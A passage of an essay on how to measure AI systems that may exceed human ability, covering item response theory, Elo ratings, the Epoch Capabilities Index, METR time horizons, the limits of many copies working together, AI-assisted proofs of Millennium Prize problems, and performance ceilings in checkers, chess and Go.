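To check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups, psychologists compare members of each group who have the same total score and see whether they do equally well on each question. If a person and a chatbot both answer 30 of 40 questions correctly, the person probably failed the ten hardest, while the chatbot may have solved those and failed ten that nearly every adult can do. Both get the same IQ, but only the person's score is a good guide to which other questions they could answer.

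A chatbot's training data may also include the test questions or similar ones. And if someone describes a picture puzzle in words for a model that can't process images, that person has already solved part of the puzzle. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a 2016 argument by José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors that researchers poorly understand what intelligence tests measure in machines. That argument predates modern chatbots, but the problem remains until someone shows that the scores predict the same things in models as in people.

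If a chatbot answered every question correctly on an IQ test that measured the same thing in chatbots and humans, we could conclude only that its IQ was at least the highest score the test can report.

### Placing questions and test-takers on one scale

Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without ranking anyone against a population. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that the theory relates answers we can observe to a trait we can't, and assumes the trait lies on a continuum.

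In the simplest version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−b)</sup>)

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, which is about 2.7.

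This makes it possible to measure a system that is better than every human. Suppose the best human mathematician solves 12% of a set of very hard problems, while an AI solves 88%. If we set the mathematician's ability at 0, the problems have a difficulty of 2 and the AI has an ability of 4. If we then write harder problems, of which this AI solves only 12%, their difficulty is 6. The mathematician would solve only about one in 400 of these, so there would be little point in testing the mathematician on them. A second AI that solves 88% of them has an ability of 8.

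Such a chain can continue as long as someone can write harder problems and tell whether the answers are right. It also works only if all the problems test the same ability. If the harder ones mostly test long, error-free calculation, the second AI may be better only at calculation, not at mathematics in general.

The method fails when a system solves every problem. Suppose an AI solves all 100 problems of difficulty 2. If its ability were 4, the chance of this would be about three in a million, so we can rule that out. The chance is about one in six for an ability of 6 and 97% for an ability of 10, and it approaches certainty as ability increases. The results therefore give a lower bound on the AI's ability but no upper bound. The highest ability that a test can distinguish is called the *test ceiling*.

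When nobody solves a problem, we learn only that its difficulty is above some level. It may be slightly too hard for the best test-taker, vastly too hard, or impossible because of a misprint.

Test designers can raise the ceiling, but they lose precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separates systems well if their ability is near that difficulty and badly otherwise. If the difficulties vary widely, the benchmark covers a greater range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

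Like Celsius, this scale has no true zero, so a model with an ability of 1.8 can't be called twice as able as one with 0.9, though the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that people are tempted to do so. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would turn the two abilities into 11.8 and 10.9 but leave all the predictions unchanged.

The difference of 0.9 means that the first model's odds of solving any given question are about two and a half times the second's. We could fairly call it "two and a half times as able" if we agreed to measure ability by odds, but few people who call a machine many times smarter than a person have odds in mind.

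### Elo ratings

Some activities have no questions, only opponents. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for them, and chess players still use it. It needs only the results of contests between pairs. The formula is nearly the same as in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−(A−B)/400</sup>)

A is the player's rating, B is the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. A player 400 points ahead is a 10-to-1 favourite. After each game, a player's rating goes up if the result was better than expected and down if it was worse.

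Not every contest has to involve a person. If one program beats the best human by 10 to 1, and a second program beats the first by 10 to 1, the second program is 800 points above the best human, even if it never plays that human.

Elo ratings also provide a way to interpret Son's claim. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a chess beginner has a rating of around 800 and a professional around 2400. That 1,600-point gap makes the professional a 10,000-to-1 favourite, so in this sense some humans are already "10,000 times better" than others. A machine that much better than the best human would be a remarkable player, but most people who hear "10,000 times smarter" probably imagine a wider gap than the one between a beginner and a professional.

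An Elo rating measures only how well a player does in the contest that produced it. Bostrom rejects Elo as a measure of superintelligence because the concern isn't how often it would win at chess. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even if the contest were in mathematics, equal steps in rating wouldn't be equal steps in mathematical ability. If my chance of beating you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, my odds of winning grow by the same factor each time, but I may not have learned the same amount each time.

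Developers can turn almost any task into a contest by asking people which of two AI answers is better. The scale is then limited by the judges' ability instead of the test's difficulty. When two systems write proofs that no voter can follow, the votes will reflect style or chance, and the better system may keep improving while its rating stays the same. In the running example, voters could compare two proposed treatments for a disease by how convincing they sound, but only a clinical trial would show which one works.

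### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index applies the idea behind item response theory to whole benchmarks. In the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−α(C−D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is high if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

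Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link them, just as two chess players can have comparable ratings without having played each other.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose them. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and fixed that benchmark's slope at 1. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. A later version of the index uses 41 benchmarks.

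In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. In *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, it gives OpenAI's new flagship model 167. That is a rise of about 41 points, roughly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rise doesn't mean Astra is a third more intelligent than GPT-4, since this scale has no true zero either.

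Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because both try to capture a broad ability, but the index isn't a rank and has no maximum. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so it is less certain than the equality of degrees on a thermometer.

For AI models, a single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the method accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. But Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Another group could therefore choose equally sensible benchmarks and get somewhat different gaps.

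The index is also limited by its benchmarks, which Epoch AI says tend to saturate within one to three years. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two far stronger models would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. Only benchmarks between these extremes help separate the best models, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

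Because the index compares AI models with each other, Astra's score of 167 doesn't show whether it is above the human level. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to fill this gap by adding human results and drawing lines for several tiers of human ability. It calls putting people and AI on one axis "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. The analysis therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, which probably describes them better but no longer puts them in a single order.

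### Hours of human work

AI ability can also be measured in hours, which many people find easier to understand than index points. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

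METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This method again uses item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the time horizon does not measure how long the AI works.

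Hours form a ratio scale, but a four-hour task need not be twice as hard as a two-hour one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI.

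A scale predicts performance less accurately when the type of task changes. METR (2026) found similar time horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

Time horizons and the Epoch index also give different impressions of the same progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship held from GPT-4 to Astra, a 41-point rise in the index would correspond to about a 300-fold increase in the time horizon. Anyone judging how much better Astra is has to choose between comparing differences and comparing ratios, as with the brain sizes of mice and chimpanzees.

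In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. If an AI succeeds at most of those, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond any METR has tried, and small changes in the results or method can move the crossing a long way.

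The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

METR can partly address this problem by adding longer tasks, but it calculates a task's human time by averaging successful attempts, so a task that no human can do has no human time. Career length also sets a practical limit. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, which is only about 12 doublings above 16 hours, and no individual could complete a longer task in that time.

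METR excludes tasks that people can easily divide, so a project that takes 1,000 people a year does not automatically count as 1,000 years of work. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The million expert instances could do a million one-hour tasks in an hour without raising their time horizon. The measure therefore suits the single-mind reading better than the many-minds reading, at least for work that is easy to divide.

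### A score that ends at 100%

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and does not measure superhuman ability. It divides human cognition into ten areas, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

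The cap prevents great strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. A system that far outperformed every human in nine areas but couldn't remember anything from one day to the next would score at most 90%. This makes the cap useful for judging whether a system has a full set of human abilities. But it makes the score useless for measuring superintelligence, because a well-educated adult and a machine far beyond all of humanity would both get 100%. Removing the cap wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to decide how many percentage points superhuman mathematics is worth.

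### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and co-authors try to measure a question's difficulty by what it demands rather than by who succeeds at it. They use 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a subject. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on each scale, using written descriptions of the levels. An AI's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each AI a profile of 18 abilities, which suits systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others.

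A question can have a level on these scales even if nobody has solved it, and the level doesn't change when people or machines improve. In this respect, demand levels suit the study of superhuman systems better than IQ or time horizons. But the highest level has no upper end, so a question slightly above level 5 and one far above it get the same rating. To rate them differently, somebody would have to describe levels 6, 7 and 8. People can probably do this for demands that grow in an obvious way, such as the number of facts to keep in mind at once. It is much harder for an ability that all humans lack, like Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", because the person describing the levels would have to recognise what a question demands.

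## Can many lesser minds do the work of one greater mind?

A million expert instances can do a million separate jobs. A much better mind would matter most on one hard problem, such as finding a treatment for a disease. Whether the instances could replace that mind depends first on whether anyone can recognise the right answer when one of them produces it.

### Many tries at one problem

If answers are easy to check, only one instance has to succeed. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. All N tries then fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and the chance of at least one success is

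1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

| Chance of success per try | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries | 1 billion tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a trillion | Almost 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If each try at a problem has probability p of succeeding, a group needs roughly 1/p tries to have a good chance of solving it. A large number of tries can make up for a small p, but for a hard problem p can be extremely small.

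Suppose a treatment depends on ten insights, and an expert has a one in ten chance of getting each one right. If nobody can check an insight until all ten are in place, a try succeeds one time in 10 billion, and a million experts with one try each have a 0.01% chance that any of them succeeds. A better mind with a one in two chance at each step succeeds one time in 1,024. It is five times as likely as an expert to get each step right, but nearly ten million times as likely to get all ten right in one try. If each insight can be checked separately, a single expert needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in total, and the better mind has little advantage. Bostrom's claim that some problems can't be divided into parts matters because, when steps can't be checked separately, the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

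The formula also assumes that p is the same for every try at the same problem. A model might solve one problem in a thousand because it reliably solves that one and has no chance at the others. A thousand tries at a randomly chosen problem would still succeed only 0.1% of the time.

The checker has to be good too. Mathematics has an excellent one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass the check count. Medicine has no comparable checker. Suppose one proposed drug in a million works, and a laboratory test passes every drug that works along with one in a thousand that don't. A million proposals would yield about one treatment and a thousand false leads, and researchers could tell them apart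 only through clinical trials.

### Voting, and mistakes that copies share

When nobody can check the answers, a group can vote. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often the majority is right if voters make their mistakes independently. If each voter is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. Voting makes the group less accurate than its members if each is right only 40% of the time, since the majority in a group of 101 is then right about 2% of the time.

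Copies of one model don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose every copy has the same misconception on 30% of questions, and on the rest each copy is right six times in seven. Each copy is then right 60% of the time overall, but a vote can correct only the mistakes that the copies don't share. A very large group would be right 70% of the time, and adding more copies wouldn't help.

A similar limit applies when a group averages numerical estimates, such as the best dose of a drug. If every pair of estimators has errors that correlate at ρ, then N of them are as accurate as

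N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent experts. Using different models, or giving the copies different evidence, could help more than adding another billion copies.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

Numbers can also save time, but only on work that several minds can do at once. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the limit in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among N workers and the rest has to be done in order, the job gets faster by a factor of

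1/((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a research project would take one expert 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be divided among several people. Ten experts would finish in 19 days, with 10 days for the part that can't be divided and 9 for the rest. A thousand experts would need just over 10 days, and a million would need almost exactly 10. Adding experts can therefore speed up work that is 90% divisible by at most a factor of ten.

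One mind that thinks ten times as fast would also finish this project in 10 days, because its speed shortens both parts. That is as fast as an unlimited number of ordinary experts could finish it.

Amdahl's law concerns a job of fixed size. A larger group may be able to finish a larger job in the same time, for example by testing every known disease mechanism instead of one. This is an advantage when the extra work is useful.

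The law also leaves out the work of keeping everyone informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form nearly half a million. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly for this reason. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in groups of AI agents that built applications. The number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger groups. The experiment measured token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents built the best software.

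### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the contrast between lesser and greater minds is mistaken. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can.

Deutsch reasons by analogy with computers. A pocket calculator does only the few operations its makers built into it, but a universal computer can run any program. Given enough time and memory, it can compute whatever any other computer can, so there is no higher class of computer. Deutsch thinks that minds cross a similar threshold once they can invent and criticise explanations on any subject, and that humans have crossed it. If so, an alien or an AI could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can add both with machines, as we already do with pencil and paper. He argues that anyone who thinks some things will always be beyond our understanding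 is claiming that the world can't be explained, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

This argument would answer the best support for the single-mind reading, which is the comparison with chimpanzees. On Deutsch's view, chimpanzees are below the threshold and we are above it, so the gap between us and them is no reason to expect another gap above us. Similarly, the step from calculators to computers doesn't lead us to expect a further kind of machine that can compute more.

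But a computation that is possible in principle may take too long to be useful. A home computer from 1982 is universal, so with enough added memory it could run a modern weather forecast, but it would finish long after the period being forecast. Karnofsky supposed that one human-level AI might use 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A person doing those operations on paper, one per second and without sleeping, would take about three million years to work through one second of the AI's thought.

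Deutsch could reply that we don't need to follow every step, because understanding a result means having an explanation of it, and explanations can be short. Physics students learn in one term what took Einstein years to work out. But short explanations help more with understanding a result than with finding it. Deutsch claims that p in the formula for repeated tries is never zero for a universal mind, but he doesn't show that it is ever large enough for a million such minds to succeed within a century.

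His argument is also a conjecture about minds, supported by a theorem about computers. Nobody has proved that the ability to invent explanations has such a threshold, or that people are above it.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Microsoft hosted an online chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and anyone who wanted to join the opposing team. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had 24 hours to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Four strong young players published recommendations, which the team discussed on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and he said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

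Nearly all of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the team played far above the level of its typical member. Voting explains only part of this. One of the four advisers, Irina Krush, a strong 15-year-old player, gathered the best analysis from the forum into her recommendations, and the team usually followed them. Many members also used chess programs.

The game is some evidence for both sides. A well-organised crowd came close to drawing with the best player in the world, but it needed 50,000 people, a day for each move and skilled advisers, and it still lost. It was also only one game, and Kasparov could read the team's discussions.

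### A general factor for groups

The psychologist Anita Woolley and co-authors tested groups more systematically in a 2010 paper in *Science*. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance. This is close to the figure for individuals that led Spearman to propose g.

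The group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (about 0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, how a group is organised matters more than the quality of its members, which would support the many-minds reading.

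Later work disputed both findings. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies and found little support for a general factor. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies, with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others published a meta-analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. The much larger sample makes the factor's existence more credible. How much it depends on individual ability is less certain, because Bates and Gupta got a very different answer and two members of the original team worked on the meta-analysis.

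Even if Woolley and Riedl are right that groups have a general factor of collective intelligence, that factor describes differences between groups. It doesn't show that a good group does better than its best member would alone, and nobody can safely extrapolate from groups of five people to a million.

### Sharing a fixed budget among AI agents

Experiments with AI can control how much thinking each group does in total, which experiments with people can't. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from three developers and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the second, a coordinator directed them. In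 the third, they exchanged messages as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing.

| Task | Organisation | Performance relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing | Messages between equals | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds of group | 39% to 70% worse |

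These are relative changes, so an 80.8% improvement would take a system from solving 35% of tasks to solving about 63%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In the planning game, each step limits which steps can follow. A single agent remembers everything it has done, while agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it.

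Kim and colleagues also estimate that groups whose agents worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, while those with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them about 4-fold. They note that earlier tests often favoured groups because the tasks needed only one answer, so a vote could correct mistakes. In a longer task, an early mistake changes the situation the agents face afterwards, so a vote at the end comes too late to correct it.

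Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is a rule of thumb, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which way of organising the agents would work best, and was correct in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it.

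The fixed budget makes this a fair test of whether dividing up a given amount of thinking helps. Defenders of the many-minds reading usually have in mind a group with more total computing. A million instances would have a million times the computing of one, and a group that wasted half of it on coordination would still have far more left than a single agent. But more computing alone would not fix the planning game, where the agents had trouble because none of them knew the whole situation.

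### Two million agents with nothing to do together

MoltBook is a social media site for AI agents, with more than two million of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to ask whether *collective intelligence* appears by itself in a large enough population. By their definition, a group has it when

g(f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub>, I) > max f<sub>i</sub>(x)

Here f<sub>i</sub>(x) is what agent i achieves alone on task x, max picks out the best of these results, and g is what the group achieves when its members interact according to I. The group must achieve more than its best member does alone. They add that it must do so without a hierarchy or procedure that someone set up in advance.

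Researchers posted tasks on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, under the names of ordinary-looking agents and waited for replies. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that often power MoltBook's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly when asked directly. Discussions on MoltBook reached the right answer for 0.14%, mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments.

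Of the 35 questions that attracted comments, four received at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. The two models working alone got five and seven right. These numbers are too small to tell whether the discussions were better than the individual answers. Giving the discussions to nine models as hints, with explicit answers removed, helped three of them, made no difference to one and hurt five.

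Easier tasks pointed to the same problem. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts across several comments. Ninety-three got no outside replies. On the other ten, 12 replies attempted a solution, and 11 of those were right. When the task was to continue counting from the last number in a thread, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and 6 of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

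The agents could mostly combine information when they tried, but they rarely tried. This is good evidence that a large population of capable agents doesn't automatically form a capable system. We can infer little from it about what the same agents could do as a team, because nobody had given them a shared task or any reason to answer a stranger's question. The definition also excludes most of the organisations that make the many-minds reading attractive, such as an aircraft manufacturer, which relies on managers and procedures.

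### Ten thousand agents and a fluid equation

The most impressive case of AI agents working together comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

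OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the speed always stays finite, and others tried to prove the opposite. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

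The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens during this work, roughly as much text as a million books. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their work between messages.

People also directed the effort. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups, including the one that found the proof. This resembles Krush's role in the chess game, on a much larger scale.

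Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents' proof relied heavily on an earlier method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but the force they needed was not smooth enough. The agents apparently found a way to make it smooth. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates in the same article that the computing cost several million dollars. If costs fell fourfold each year, the slower rate of progress that Genewein and colleagues consider, the same run would cost a few dollars in ten years.

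Lean gives mathematicians good reason to trust the result, but it only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that this statement is the right one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version still solves the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

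It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model, and reported no attempt by a single agent with the same model and a similar amount of computing. Its later results suggest the model mattered a great deal. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems it had given the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing for each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report in *Scientific American* that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

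Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, which would be about 6% of the problems it tried. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Even so, Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

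A list of successes reveals little about p without the number of attempts. When OpenAI announced ten results in August at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

The October agents worked in parallel on different problems and didn't need to cooperate. They show how much a developer can gain by copying one very capable mathematician, but they aren't an example of a group solving a problem that its members couldn't solve alone. Navier–Stokes may be such an example. To find out, OpenAI would have to let one agent work on it alone for as many tokens as the group used, which would take far longer, and see whether it solved the problem.

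A later case suggests the same thing as October's. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He says that he chose the approach, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Reports conflict on how far others have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified it, while the newspaper's other report says that nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that the formal statement correctly states the hypothesis.

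OpenAI has also announced a proof of half of another Millennium Prize Problem, showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its Lean version matched the problem. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not published. If Deutsch is right, they could understand it given enough time.

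The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, more minds of the same quality would have been enough, because Balaban had already found the approach and the rest was long, complicated work. Witten thinks nobody has found such an approach for the other half, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

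## How far above human performance can a system go?

The *performance ceiling* of a task is the best result any system could achieve on it. People have already reached the ceiling in noughts and crosses. The game is a draw unless someone makes a mistake, and a child can learn not to make one in an afternoon, so neither a better mind nor a million more minds could beat a careful ten-year-old. Other tasks leave more room to improve on human performance.

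### Checkers, chess and Go

In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers after 18 years of work, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, but the team didn't have to examine them all. They worked out the correct result for each of the 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions. No future program, however intelligent, can do better than draw against theirs.

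The best human was already close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's earlier program by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Even a perfect program could have beaten him only in the rare games where he made a losing mistake.

Nobody has solved chess, but programs play it far better than people. The highest human Elo rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the strongest engines are rated around 3600 on engine rating lists. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because engines hardly ever play rated games against people. The best engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them begin from positions that favour one side.

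Draws limit how high a rating can go. If a player draws a share d of games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, the Elo formula puts the perfect opponent ahead by

400 × log<sub>10</sub>((2 − d)/d)

points. Someone who draws one game in 50 is about 800 points below perfection, and someone who draws nine in ten is only 35 points below. If today's best engines could draw nine games in ten against a perfect player, chess ratings would have almost no room left above them, even if the perfect player understood every position far better. Their draws with each other don't prove that they could, since they may share the same blind spots.

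Go has a more convenient unit for differences in strength, the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, and won. Top professionals now seem to be about two or three stones weaker than the strongest programs. Before such programs existed, professionals guessed they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, the programs have already covered most of the distance between top professionals and perfect play, but those professionals had never met a much stronger player and so were not in a good position to judge.

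This superiority looks small when measured in stones, because two or three stones is also the gap between amateurs two or three ranks apart. Yet without the extra stones, a professional would lose nearly every game.

Strong programs can also have weaknesses that no good human player has. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-authors trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat it. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author, learned the method and used it to beat a top program in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help.

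Retraining has not removed the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and others tested three defences: training on positions that show the trick, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. Programs trained since may do better, but the finding shows that a system can play far better than people against normal opponents and still lose to someone who looks for its weaknesses.

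### Where Narayanan and Kapoor expect a low ceiling

Games may be a poor guide to how far systems can surpass people in other work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines dominate chess because of speed, which matters little in most real tasks. They expect few of those tasks to allow as large a lead over people as chess does. In many others, they think chance plays such a large part that trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

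They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Persuasion

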